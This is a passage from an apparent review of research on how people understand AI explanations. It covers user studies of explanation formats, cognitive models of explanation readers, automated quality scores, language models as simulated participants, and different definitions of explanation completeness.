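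For the next 20 houses, people estimated the AI's price before seeing it. This directly tested whether they had learned how the AI behaved, and no group did better than any other. In the last part, people chose whether to use the AI's price or their own. The interval group chose the AI's price more often than the group without explanations when people had full information about the house.

Greater reliance on the AI could also explain the interval group's better estimates at the start. The AI was reasonably accurate and its predicted price was on the screen, so anyone who moved their estimate towards it would usually have got closer to the true price, whether or not they understood the explanation.

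### Why similar cases beat feature weights

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people, most of whom had a lot of experience with machine learning, to think aloud while using an AI. Half judged whether somebody earned more than $50,000, and the rest guessed a person's profession from a short biography.

Each participant first decided 16 cases alone, then again with the AI's prediction and an explanation. For half the cases, the explanation was LIME feature weights, shown as bars or coloured words. For the other half, it was two similar cases from the training data, each with the AI's prediction and the correct answer. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was right 62.5% of the time.

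| Task | Alone | With feature weights | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

These scores measure how often people made the right decision, not how well they could predict the AI. The results are exploratory because there were so few participants. People did better with similar cases than they did alone, and the improvement was statistically significant for professions but not quite for income.

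The participants' comments suggest three reasons why similar cases worked better. First, they interfered less with people's own judgement. One person admitted to scanning the coloured words instead of reading the biography. Second, participants sometimes learned something about the task from them. One learned from an example that an organisation was connected with teaching, and changed a wrong answer of "psychologist" to "teacher". Third, they exposed the AI's mistakes. If it had misjudged two similar people, participants had good reason to doubt its latest prediction.

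Totals from the counts that Chen and colleagues report show how much this third reason mattered. When the AI was right, people made the correct decision in 114 of 130 cases with each format. When it was wrong, they were correct in 34 of 78 cases with similar examples but only 16 of 78 with feature weights. Of those 34 correct decisions, 20 came from the 23 cases in which the AI had got both examples wrong. People were correct in 14 of the other 55 cases.

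In this study, whenever the AI got both examples wrong, its new prediction was wrong too. People could see those mistakes when shown the examples, but not when shown the feature weights, which came without correct answers. Weights shown alongside the AI's record on similar cases might have worked just as well as the examples.

### What recurs and what depends on the setting

In studies that measured both, the choice of explanation usually affected people's ratings more than their performance. Performance improved most clearly when people received additional information, such as a value that would have changed the app's decision or a record of the AI's past mistakes. There is much less evidence that presenting the *same* information differently improves understanding. People consistently ask for concise explanations, and many want to combine formats. For example, some participants in the fake-review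 study wanted a short text with a few highlighted words.

The ranking of formats changes with the task, partly because very different explanations can share a name. In SafeLimit, a counterfactual was a sentence about one number. In the hospital study, it was a set of graphs in which three to five measurements changed over time. Clinicians could reasonably find the graphs harder than a ranked list, even though drivers preferred a counterfactual sentence to a causal one. A result for one kind of counterfactual may therefore not apply to the other.

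Experience with charts and explanation tools seems to reduce the benefit of adding words. The public found text easier than a chart with the same content, but medical students did not. Professional roles may also affect what people want from an explanation. After using the explanations, physicians in the hospital study considered them more important than before, while nurses' views did not change. Brown and colleagues suspect this is because physicians make more diagnoses and treatment plans, while nurses more often follow set procedures.

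## Can models of human reasoning show why a format works or fails?

A study comparing two formats can show that people do worse with one without showing why. They may have misread the explanation, forgotten it or never used it. Some researchers investigate this by writing a cognitive model, a program that works through an explanation to an answer using the steps they think a person takes. If the program gets the same cases right and wrong as people do, that is some evidence that people take those steps. The researchers can then compare them with the steps a format requires, which makes this the most direct way to study process match.

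### Comparing the AI's map with your own

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto model how people interpret saliency maps. In the model, people start out expecting the AI to decide as they would. They then imagine the map they would draw to justify each possible answer, and compare these maps with the AI's. The more the AI's map resembles the one they imagined for an answer, the more they believe the AI gave that answer.

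Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, combines these two steps:

P(answer | map) = P(map | answer) × P(answer) / sum of P(map | answer) × P(answer) over all possible answers

P(answer) is the prior, which is how likely the reader thinks each answer is before seeing the map. P(map | answer) is the likelihood, which is the probability that the reader would have drawn this map to justify that answer.

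The likelihood comes from the universal law of generalization, which the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987. Under this law, people's tendency to extend a property from one thing to another falls exponentially as the two seem further apart, so each equal step in distance cuts it by the same fraction. Shepard's evidence came from simple things such as geometric shapes, colours and Morse code signals.

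Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested the law on photographs of animals, fruit and vegetables. They asked 2,406 people questions such as how likely one animal was to have an invented enzyme if another did, and added 214,200 existing similarity ratings. An exponential curve fitted the judgements closely, with an average correlation of 0.96 after correction for noise. The researchers worked out the distances between photographs from the same judgements, so their result supports the shape of the curve but doesn't show how to measure the distance between two saliency maps.

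Yang, Folke and Shafto measured it with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps highlight the same pixels in the same proportions and 0 when they have no highlighted pixels in common. The likelihood is then:

P(map | answer) = λ × e^(−λ × (1 − similarity))

The number λ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less alike. It is the only part of the model the researchers adjusted to fit people's answers.

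Suppose a photograph shows a barn beside a flagpole. Before seeing the AI's map, the reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI answered "barn" and a 30% chance that it answered "flagpole". The map mostly highlights the pole, so it is more like the map the reader would draw for "flagpole". The numbers, including a λ of 2.75, are made up. The table leaves out the λ at the front of the formula because it is the same for both answers and cancels out.

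| | Barn | Flagpole |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Similarity to the reader's own map | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| e^(−2.75 × (1 − similarity)) | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| Prior × the row above | 0.078 | 0.100 |
| Belief after seeing the map | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The map has changed the reader's mind, but only by a small margin. With a λ of 1, the reader would still favour "barn" (0.61), and with a λ of 5, they would be fairly sure of "flagpole" (0.76).

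According to this formula, how much a map changes the reader's belief depends on the difference between the two similarities. A map that looks equally like both imagined maps doesn't change the reader's belief, however sensible it looks. This could explain why heat maps failed to help people predict how an AI would classify two kinds of fox. People would probably circle much the same parts of the animal for either answer, so any heat map would be about equally similar to both. The formula also suggests that researchers who calculate content overlap should compare the machine's map with human maps for the wrong answer as well as the right one.

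### How well the theory predicted readers

Yang, Folke and Shafto preregistered their model and hypotheses before collecting data. They used 89 images, 59 of which the AI had misclassified, and saliency maps made by Bayesian teaching. To measure the prior, they asked 41 people which of two categories the AI had chosen, without showing them a map. Another 46 people answered the same questions with the maps. They also had 65 people draw around the areas of each image that were important for the true category, and 72 people do the same for the other category. They used the average drawings as the reader's imagined maps.

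The results supported all six preregistered hypotheses. Without maps, people expected the AI to choose the true category 73% of the time. The maps improved people's predictions by about 14 percentage points when the AI was wrong and worsened them by about 3 points when it was right. The model predicted a gain of 12 points and a loss of 2, without information about which answers were wrong. Across individual images, the share of people who correctly predicted the AI's answer had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share the model predicted. The researchers had not preregistered this last analysis.

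The 0.86 is less impressive than it looks because the model starts from other people's answers to the same images, so it would have predicted many responses well even if the maps had made no difference. A better test is to compare the full model with versions that lack part of the theory. The researchers repeatedly fitted λ to 88 images and predicted the remaining one. The full model had smaller errors than a version that used only the prior, a version that compared maps by adding up their pixel differences, and a version in which the likelihood did not fall steadily with distance. All three differences were statistically significant, and the smallest was with the version that added up pixel differences.

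These comparisons are good evidence that readers took account of what the maps highlighted, but weaker evidence that readers imagined maps of their own. If a map highlights a pole, a reader can choose "flagpole" without imagining a map, and the model would usually predict the same answer. The researchers also excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew around the true category because their drawings differed too much from the average, so the imagined maps were tidier than real readers' would be.

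### What people do with scores for each attribute

To learn how people use tables of numbers, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, first had twenty students think aloud while predicting an AI's decisions from five attributes, such as a wine's alcohol content and acidity. Each student tried two of three conditions: no explanation, importance scores or attributions. An importance score shows how much an attribute mattered, and an attribution also shows which answer the attribute supported.

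The researchers sorted what the students said into four strategies and wrote a program for each. They then collected predictions from 335 people online and identified which strategy best matched each person's answers. The table gives the results for people who could see importance scores, as ranges across three datasets.

| Strategy | What the person does | Share with importance scores |
|---|---|---|
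| Add up the scores | Guesses which answer each attribute supports, then adds up the scores on each side | 37–39% |
| Use the same attributes every time | Picks a few attributes that seem to matter, ignores the explanation and recalls similar cases | 22–35% |
| Use the highest-scoring attributes | Looks at the attributes with the highest scores for this case and recalls cases with similar values | 18–37% |
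| Look for patterns in the scores | Ignores the attributes' values, as in "if acidity matters more than alcohol, it's type 1" | 3–7% |

People who could see attributions all matched the first strategy. (These figures exclude the 14% of participants whose answers looked random.) The attributions showed evidence for each answer as bars in opposite directions, so the obvious approach was to weigh one side against the other. Importance scores didn't show direction, so people had to remember it, and many stopped using the explanation. Adding up was also the most accurate strategy for people with importance scores, so a designer could help readers by showing the direction of each score. The average accuracy of the two groups would not have revealed why they differed.

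CoAX, the model that contains these strategies, assumes that people predict an AI's decision by recalling earlier cases. Each remembered case gets a weight:

weight = e^(−α × distance) × (time since the person saw it)^(−0.5)

The first part is Shepard's law again, with α setting how quickly the weight falls as cases become less alike. The second part represents forgetting, so a case from four minutes ago counts half as much as an equally similar case from one minute ago. The model excludes cases that have faded too far to be recalled. If the remembered refusals have a total weight of 3 and the remembered offers have a total weight of 1, CoAX predicts "refuse" with a probability of 3/4. For the adding-up strategy, the memories supply only the direction of each attribute, and the model adds the scores.

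The researchers fitted the strategy and its settings to each person's answers in blocks of 18 test cases. They compared CoAX with three ordinary machine learning programs: a decision tree, a small neural network and one that copies the answers to the most similar past cases. The percentages in the table below, converted from the published scores, are the typical probability that each model gave to the answer a person chose. Guessing would give 50%. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) measures the same fit but adds a penalty for each adjustable number in a model, and lower is better.

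| Explanation type | CoAX | Best of the other three | BIC, CoAX | BIC, best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 56% | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Importance scores | 68% | 55% | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Attributions | 73% | 65% | 25.7 | 21.3 |

CoAX fitted people's answers better in all three conditions, but some of its advantage came from having more adjustable parameters. After a penalty for the extra parameters, its lead was small in two conditions, and it fell behind the neural network for attributions. CoAX is still more useful for explaining mistakes, because a neural network that imitates people's answers doesn't show which strategy they used. However, two strategies can produce the same 18 answers, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues inferred the strategies from the answers without asking the online participants how they had reasoned.

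### Why people forgot rules more than weights

*Rules or Weights?*, by the same three researchers, extends their approach to weights and decision trees and introduces a model called CoXAM. Each explanation approximated the AI's overall behaviour rather than a single decision. One format was a list of weights, which readers multiply by the attributes of a wine or mushroom before adding the results. The other was a decision tree, a branching set of if-then rules.

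Twenty-four students thought aloud while predicting the AI's classifications and while changing one attribute to reverse them. The researchers identified seven strategies. One, which did not depend on the explanation format, was to repeat a change the student had made earlier. The table gives the other six.

| Task | With weights | With a decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output (forward) | Multiply and add roughly, skipping small terms | Follow the branches from the top, checking one threshold at a time |
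| | Judge by eye whether the main attributes are high or low and which way they point | |
| Change the output (counterfactual) | Calculate how far the total is from zero and divide by one attribute's weight | Move an attribute across a threshold, usually at the first or last branch |
| | Move an influential attribute until the output seems likely to change | |

In the main study, 340 people each did 40 tasks of both kinds. They could see the explanation in some tasks and had to rely on memory in others. People who had learned the tree predicted 79% of the AI's mushroom classifications correctly with the tree in view and 64% from memory. For wine, they scored 75% and 64%. People who had learned the weights did about equally well either way.

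CoXAM offers one explanation for why weights are easier to remember than decision trees. It stores each weight as a single memory, which people recall from the attribute's name, such as alcohol or acidity. They can forget the exact numbers and still remember that alcohol counts strongly in a wine's favour, which is often enough. For a tree, they have to remember which attribute each branch tests, the threshold, where each side leads and the answer at the end. People also confuse thresholds when the same attribute appears at several branches. One student remembered a threshold as 0.56 when it was 0.72.

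To follow a path through a tree, a person also has to get every one of these memories right. A path through three branches needs about ten of them: an attribute, a threshold and a direction at each branch, then the final answer. Someone who recalls each one correctly 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting the whole path right. A person who forgets one weight can still use the others, but forgetting a branch can make the rest of the tree useless. Popowski and colleagues draw a similar distinction between cognitive and computational simplicity. A computer can easily run a tree with three levels, but the tree is still hard for a person to remember.

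The tree was sometimes the better format. With the explanation in view, people predicted mushroom classifications much better with the tree (79%) than with the weights (66%), probably because the mushroom data didn't suit a simple sum. From memory, people did better on wine with the weights (72%) than with the tree (64%). A similar score whether the weights are in view or recalled from memory doesn't prove that people remembered them well. People may have made little use of the weights in either case, which is quite possible for the mushrooms.

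### Why changing an output is harder than predicting it

To predict an output from weights, people only need to know whether the total is above or below zero, but to change the output, they have to work backwards from the total to an attribute's value. One student had a total of 290 and a weight of 90 for a mushroom's height, so the height had to fall by a little over 3. The students couldn't calculate this without seeing the weights. Some attributes also had too little influence to reverse the output, even at their lowest possible value.

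People are also less likely to succeed by luck in the counterfactual task. Guessing gets 50% on a forward task, but in the counterfactual task people had to choose one of six attributes, a direction and an amount. On wine, they succeeded in 44% of counterfactual tasks with weights and 27% with the tree. The 44% may reflect more understanding than 55% on a forward task, and the raw percentages exaggerate how much worse people understood.

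The task was also harder because the explanations were not perfectly faithful to the AI. The researchers chose cases in which the explanation matched the AI's output 90% of the time, but the two outputs did not necessarily change at the same point. Someone could follow the explanation and move a wine's alcohol content just past the tree's threshold, and the AI might still give its old answer. In CoXAM's simulations, larger changes succeeded more often. Many people also seem to have given up on reasoning backwards. By CoXAM's estimate, participants repeated an earlier change, the least successful strategy, in about 43% of counterfactual tasks with the tree.

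CoXAM chooses between strategies by subtracting the cost of time from the chance of being right:

value = chance of a correct answer − γ × time taken

If γ is one percentage point per second, a strategy that takes two seconds longer has to be more than two points more accurate to be worth using. For people who saw both formats on the wine task, following the tree scored higher in the model than judging the weights by eye. Judging by eye was slightly more accurate, but it took an estimated 11.1 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the tree. Saving time is therefore a plausible reason why people prefer rules, but the study hasn't shown that people chose them for that reason, because the time estimates rest partly on assumed values, such as one second to read an item and two seconds for a calculation.

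The researchers fitted three numbers to each person's answers, including γ and how easily the person forgets. CoXAM closely matched people's average accuracy on the forward tasks across 12 conditions, with a correlation of 0.91 and a typical error of 1.8 points. It fitted people's answers better than simpler programs did, except that on the mushroom data, a program that only followed the tree had a better BIC. CoXAM was much less accurate at predicting individuals, typically giving a person's actual answer a probability of only 58% to 62% (again converted from the published scores).

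On counterfactual tasks, CoXAM's correlation with average accuracy was lower, at 0.72, and its typical error was 5.5 points. CoXAM was better at predicting which attribute people would change than a program that favoured the attributes most important to the AI. However, the BIC scores published for this comparison don't penalise CoXAM for its extra parameters, and the usual penalty would remove most or all of its lead in four of the six conditions.

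### Scoring explanations without simulating a reader

A researcher with thousands of heat maps may only want to know which ones people would like. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues trained a program called PASTA to predict this. Twenty-four people gave about 633,000 ratings of explanations for image classifications, including heat maps and lists of concepts. An existing AI model for images and text turns each explanation into a string of numbers, and a small neural network learns to predict the most common of five people's ratings from those numbers.

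The researchers tested PASTA on images and explanation methods it had not seen in training. The table compares one of the best versions of PASTA with a single human rater on four of the six questions people answered, using the rank correlation between each one's ratings and the most common rating.

| Question | PASTA | One human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Is it consistent with how I would explain the answer? | 0.50 | 0.84 |
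| Can it be trusted? | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Could people of any background understand it? | 0.22 | 0.74 |

The figures for human raters may be slightly too high, because each rater's own answer helped decide which rating was the most common. Even so, PASTA's predictions followed people's ratings only loosely on the two questions closest to intuitive understandability. The predictions followed the ratings more closely on whether an explanation matched what people would have said themselves, which measures plausibility.

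Kazmierczak and colleagues showed the danger of treating the PASTA score as a goal by modifying an existing explanation method to produce heat maps that scored higher. When they optimised only for the score, the method highlighted areas that hadn't mattered to the AI and left out some that had. In one example, the predicted rating rose from 4.13 to 4.32 while a measure of faithfulness fell from 0.098 to 0.033. When they also gave some weight to the AI's behaviour, the maps became slightly more precise without these highlighting errors.

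MST-C, a score that Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, uses no human ratings. It measures how compact a heat map is, on the theory that people find a few solid patches easier to read than scattered dots. The program keeps the top 20% of pixels, draws the smallest outline that encloses them without any inward bends, and finds the shortest network of lines that connects them all. The score is:

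MST-C = (1 / √area inside the outline) × (number of pixels / length of the network)

The researchers also multiply the result by the length of the image's diagonal to get more convenient numbers. Before that step, four pixels in a two-by-two block score 1 × 4/3 = 1.33. Four pixels at the corners of a square with sides of 10 score 0.1 × 4/30 = 0.013, a hundredth of the first score.

Grad-CAM, which produces large soft patches, had average MST-C scores of 198 and 265 on two neural networks. SHAP and integrated gradients, which produce speckled maps, scored between 116 and 122. Mesgari and colleagues checked MST-C against other computed scores and their own impressions of the maps, but not against readers' ratings or performance. MST-C correlated with existing measures of simplicity and had no consistent relationship with faithfulness. It also tends to be higher for blobs. When the researchers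 gradually blurred one type of map, the score peaked well after the point where they thought the map looked best. MST-C can therefore describe the shape of a heat map, but nobody has shown that it predicts how easily people read one.

### When can a simulated reader replace a real one?

Language models are another possible substitute for human participants, and they can attempt almost any study that a researcher can put into words and pictures. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave adapted versions of five user studies to 14 models to test whether they would rank the explanations as people had. They compared rankings because a model can put explanations in the same order as people do even when its scores differ from theirs.

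A simulated participant can rank explanation formats correctly if its errors are similar for each format. In the study of the alcohol-limit app, people predicted 63.6% of decisions correctly after counterfactual explanations and 61.4% after causal ones. If a simulated participant scored 10 points too high in both groups, counterfactuals would still rank first. If it scored 5 points too high with counterfactual explanations and 8 points too high with causal ones, the order would reverse (68.6% against 69.4%). The ranking is therefore least reliable when the formats perform similarly and researchers most need help choosing between them.

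One of the five studies tested how well three explanation dashboards helped 70 healthcare professionals improve a model. Twelve of the 14 language models ranked the dashboards in an order that correlated positively with the human ranking, but only five did so reliably. With three dashboards, half of all possible rankings correlate positively, so a positive correlation from one language model is weak evidence. Kenny and colleagues expect language models to complement user tests, not replace them.

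Simulated readers are most useful before a study, when a wrong prediction does little harm. Bin Rawshan and colleagues ran virtual experiments with 100 simulated people per condition and varied the number of attributes from one to nine. As attributes were added, simulated accuracy fell without explanations and rose with attributions. Testing every combination on real people would be expensive, but a designer could use this result to choose two or three versions worth testing. CoAX and CoXAM recommend using simulated readers this way, to form hypotheses for studies with real participants.

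A simulated reader is much less useful for discovering how people misunderstand a new format. CoAX and CoXAM contain only strategies that a few dozen students described. When people looked at a heat map over a wavy line, some described the coloured areas and ignored the line, and a model without that mistake built in could not have predicted it. For the same reason, a model based on students may not apply to loan officers, who bring their own knowledge of what makes a borrower risky. PASTA and MST-C can't replace a test of understanding for any group, because neither predicts whether a reader will be right about the AI.

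*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of using language models as participants. Researchers can adjust the prompts or the model until its answers look human, then treat it as interchangeable with people. Or they can also collect some human answers, measure how far the simulated ones are off, and correct for the difference. Suppose an explanation improves simulated readers' predictions by 12 points, and a smaller study with both real and simulated readers suggests the simulation overstates the gain by 4 points. The corrected estimate is 8 points. Under stated assumptions, this kind of correction can give valid and more precise results for less money than a study with people alone. One necessary assumption is that the people in the smaller study resemble the eventual readers, because researchers can't learn from a sample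 of students how far the simulation is off for loan applicants.

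## What counts as a comprehensive explanation?

In comparisons of explanation formats, people's performance improved most clearly when an explanation gave them extra information. This suggests that people understand an AI better when an explanation covers more. Testing that requires measuring how much an explanation covers, but researchers use "complete" and "comprehensive" in at least five senses.

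| Sense | Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of causes | How much of what drove the decision does the explanation mention? | Compare it with the model, if someone can list the model's causes |
| Erasure comprehensiveness | How far does the model's confidence fall without the parts the explanation names? | Run the model on altered inputs |
| Generality | How many other cases does the explanation fit? | Run the model on other cases |
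| Perceived completeness | Does anything seem to be missing? | Ask people |
| Complete narrative | Does the explanation leave readers to guess part of the story? | Check it against a list of parts, then ask people what they assumed |

### The whole truth and nothing but the truth

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrows two terms from formal logic. A logical system is sound if every statement it can produce is true, and complete if it can produce every true statement. An explanation is sound to the extent that each of its claims is true of the model ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it describes all of the model ("the whole truth"). Completeness is comprehensiveness in the most basic sense.

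The loan model refuses anyone who earns less than £45,000 and has more than £5,000 of card debt. An explanation that lists only income is fully sound but covers one of the two causes. An explanation that lists income, card debt and postcode covers both causes but wrongly includes postcode. When researchers know the model's real causes, they can score soundness as precision and comprehensiveness as recall. The first explanation then scores 1.00 for soundness and 0.50 for comprehensiveness, and the second scores 0.67 and 1.00.

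*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives examples of explanations that lose soundness or completeness. Explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree reduces soundness, because the tree is a different model. Showing only the 10 most informative of a model's 10,000 features reduces completeness. Those ten are 0.1% of the features but could account for most of a particular decision, so the size of the reduction depends on whether one counts features or their influence on the decision.

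The definition also covers the whole system, not just one decision. Kulesza and colleagues varied the completeness of a music recommender's explanations partly by adding kinds of information, such as an overview of the program's method and how certain it was. An explanation can therefore give every cause of one refusal and still be incomplete, because it describes little of the model.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on computed measures of explanation quality in *Unifying VXAI*, and merged soundness and completeness as "fidelity". They argue that a heat map misrepresents the model whether it omits an important feature or adds an irrelevant one, and that the two errors are hard to measure separately. But the errors can mislead people in different ways. An applicant who hears only about income may not think of paying off the card, while one who also hears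 about the postcode may move house unnecessarily.

Nobody has a list of the true causes of a large neural network's decision, so researchers can't directly check whether an explanation is comprehensive. They often test the model's behaviour instead.

### Deleting words and measuring the model's confidence

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled a benchmark of seven collections of texts in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. They proposed two scores that don't depend on those marks. In the formulas, x is the full input, r is the set of words the explanation names, and m is the model's confidence in its original answer:

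erasure comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model reads the applicant's note and is 0.90 confident in a refusal, and an explanation lists the words *lost*, *job*, *missed* and *payments*. The model's confidence in a refusal drops to 0.35 if we remove those four words, and to 0.80 if we keep only those words.

- Erasure comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. A higher score is better, because it means the model depended on the named words.
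- Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Despite the name, a *lower* score is better, because it means the named words were nearly enough by themselves.

An erasure comprehensiveness of zero means the model was just as confident without the words, and a negative score means it became more confident.

Longer explanations have an advantage, since removing the words in an explanation that names every word leaves the model with nothing. DeYoung and colleagues suggest removing only as many words as people marked on average in that collection. Researchers can also remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. The table shows these averages for a model that classified film reviews. The first column of scores measures how highly each method ranked the words that people had marked.

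| Method | Agreement with human marks | Erasure comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Gradients | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Random order | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

LIME's ordering matched human judgments barely better than a random one, yet LIME had the best erasure scores. Attention weights, which come from inside the network, matched human judgments best. Plausibility and faithfulness also diverged in several, but not all, of the other collections. LIME may have had an advantage on the erasure test because both work by altering the input.

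A more basic objection is that deletion creates unnatural inputs. Without the four named words, the applicant's note begins "I my in March and two card". The model probably never saw such a sentence in training, so some of the fall in confidence may come from the garbled text rather than the lost evidence. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) similarly warn against trusting a counterfactual without further checks if the altered case is unlike most of the training data.

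Deleting random words from film reviews lowered the model's confidence by only 0.06, so deletion alone probably doesn't explain LIME's 0.19. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because removing *lost* and *missed* does more damage to a sentence than removing *all* or *by*. Another method, ROAR, retrains the model after each round of deletions so that it adapts to the gaps. But the retrained model is not the one that made the decision, and it may rely on different words.

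### How many other cases the explanation fits

Sokol and Flach use "completeness" in yet another sense, to mean how well an explanation of one case generalises to others. They suggest measuring the share of all cases to which the explanation applies, and checking whether it is correct for similar cases.

We need to measure both how many cases an explanation applies to and how often it is correct for them. Suppose a bank refuses applicants who earn less than £45,000 and owe more than £5,000. Of 1,000 applicants, 400 earn less than £45,000, and 100 of those also owe more than £5,000. The explanation "The bank refuses people who earn less than £45,000" applies to 40% of applicants but is correct for only a quarter of them. With the debt condition included, the explanation applies to just 10% of applicants but is correct for all of them. Sokol and Flach recommend stating the conditions under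 which an explanation holds, so that people know how far they can generalise it.

Dembinsky and colleagues have a separate criterion, "coverage", which measures whether a method can produce an explanation for every input. A method could do that and still give each applicant an explanation that fits nobody else.

### Why some explanations seem complete

Any explanation can be taken further. An applicant who learns that the threshold is £45,000 can ask why the bank chose it, and then why it had that reason. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought the idea of a complete explanation was self-defeating, because there are infinitely many aspects to explain. People nevertheless judge some explanations to be more complete than others. Zemla and colleagues (2017) found that people tended to think less of everyday explanations that seemed incomplete, with a correlation of −0.65 between how incomplete an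 explanation seemed and how good they thought it was.

Korman and Khemlani, in *How people detect incomplete explanations*, propose that an explanation seems complete when people can fit it into a single causal model. By this they mean a mental picture of one possible course of events. Their theory gives different predictions for three structures:

- **Chain:** being outside made you breathe in pollen, and breathing in pollen made you sneeze. The two statements share a middle event, so they join into one sequence.
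- **Common effect:** being outside made you sneeze, and having a cold made you sneeze. People need two pictures, because a single one would show you outside with a cold.
- **Common cause:** being outside made you sneeze, and being outside gave you frostbite. People again need two pictures, because nothing connects the sneezing with the frostbite.

Holding several possibilities in mind is harder than holding one, and according to the theory, this extra effort is how people notice that something is missing. *New theory on explanatory completeness*, which introduces later experiments by the same researchers, extends the idea to any unspecified causal link in an explanation.

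To test the theory, Korman and Khemlani asked people to imagine they were teachers marking students' explanations of an event, C. The explanations covered invented topics, so people could not fill gaps from memory. In one example, releasing a valve causes a machine called a Zindo to engage a pump, which causes the Zindo to narrow an aperture. Participants rated each explanation from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete).

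| Structure | Explanation of C | Experiment 1 (51 people) | Experiment 2 (50 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A causes B, and B causes C | 3.56 | 3.26 |
| Common effect | A causes C, and B causes C | 3.02 | 2.83 |
| Common cause | A causes B, and A causes C | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| Single link | A causes C | 2.71 | Not tested |

Chains scored significantly higher than common effects and common causes in both experiments. But the low rating for single links contradicts the theory, since "A causes C" needs only one picture. Korman and Khemlani treat this rating as an exception and suggest that people also want to know what lies behind an immediate cause.

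The common-cause result has another possible explanation. The statement that A causes B does nothing to explain C, so people had only one relevant link to judge. Comparing chains with common effects is fairer because both statements are relevant in both cases. The gap there was still about half a point.

Even an unbroken chain of causes can leave people with questions. In *Explanatory Completeness* (Korman and Khemlani, 2017), people chose which questions to ask about a chain of causes. They noticed breaks in the chain, but many also asked about the first event.

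These experiments did not involve AI, but the theory implies that a feature attribution may seem incomplete even if it includes everything the model used, because a list of weights presents several separate causes of one output (a common-effect structure). An explanation that presents a smooth causal chain may seem complete even if it omits an important cause.

### What readers invent when something is missing

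People can also fail to notice a gap because they have filled it themselves. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, draw on research into how people explain one another's actions to list what an explanation of an AI should contain. In their example, a self-driving car crashes into a wall. Debris on the camera made its software read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so the car was going too fast when it hit a hidden bump and left the road. A full explanation has four parts:

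- *Representation causes* are the facts that shaped what the AI took the situation to be: the sign, the camera and the debris.
- The *internal representation* is what the AI took the situation to be: a road with a 50 km/h limit.
- *External causes* affected the outcome but not the AI's view of the situation: the bump.
- The *contrast case* is what would have been different otherwise: with a clean camera, the software would have read the sign correctly.

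Jacovi and colleagues argue that an explanation needs both the internal representation and its causes, because people who get only one will guess the other.

Feature attribution shows which parts of the input caused an output, but not how the model represented them. Suppose a loan model refuses applicants who mention months in their notes. If an applicant writes that they lost a job in March, an accurate explanation highlights *March*. The applicant may assume that the model treated the word as the date of the job loss. They would then expect the model to accept an applicant who wrote "I was promoted in March", but it would refuse that applicant too.

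Conversely, many written explanations describe what the model detected but not what in the input caused the detection. If a model classifies a cat as a carnivore "because it has whiskers", people will probably assume it detected the cat's whiskers, when it could have been responding to long blades of grass in the background. An explanation that consists of a similar training image leaves out both parts. Someone who sees a tiger next to the cat has to guess which shared feature mattered and how the model interpreted it.

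A researcher can check which of the four parts an explanation contains by reading it. To find out what people have invented to fill in the missing parts, the researcher has to ask them, or test their predictions on cases where a likely guess would be wrong. Jacovi and colleagues only worked through hypothetical examples with an imagined reader, so they don't show how often people guess wrongly or how much adding the missing parts would help.

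Supplying the missing parts could also make an explanation less faithful, because a neural network may have no internal representation that fits into a sentence. Jacovi and colleagues also recommend letting people change the input and see what the model does, which would expose a wrong guess without anyone having to describe the network's inner workings. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations to prevent people from inferring things that neither the model nor the explanation supports.

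### One refusal, three explanations

An explanation can be comprehensive in one sense but not in another, even for a model as simple as the two-part loan rule. The table below scores three explanations for the applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £8,000. The model's confidence in a refusal is always either 1 or 0. The calculation "removes" a fact by replacing it with the figure for a typical customer (an income of £50,000 or a debt of £2,000).

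| Explanation | Causes covered | Erasure comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Fit with the 1,000 applicants | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You lost your job, which lowered your income, and your low income led to the refusal | 1 of 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 (worst) | Applies to 400, right about 100 | Chain |
| Your income of £30,000 led to the refusal, and your debt of £8,000 led to the refusal | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 (best) | Applies only to people with the same figures | Common effect |
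| The model refuses anyone who earns less than £45,000 and owes more than £5,000 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 (best) | Applies to 100, right about all 100 | Two causes acting together |

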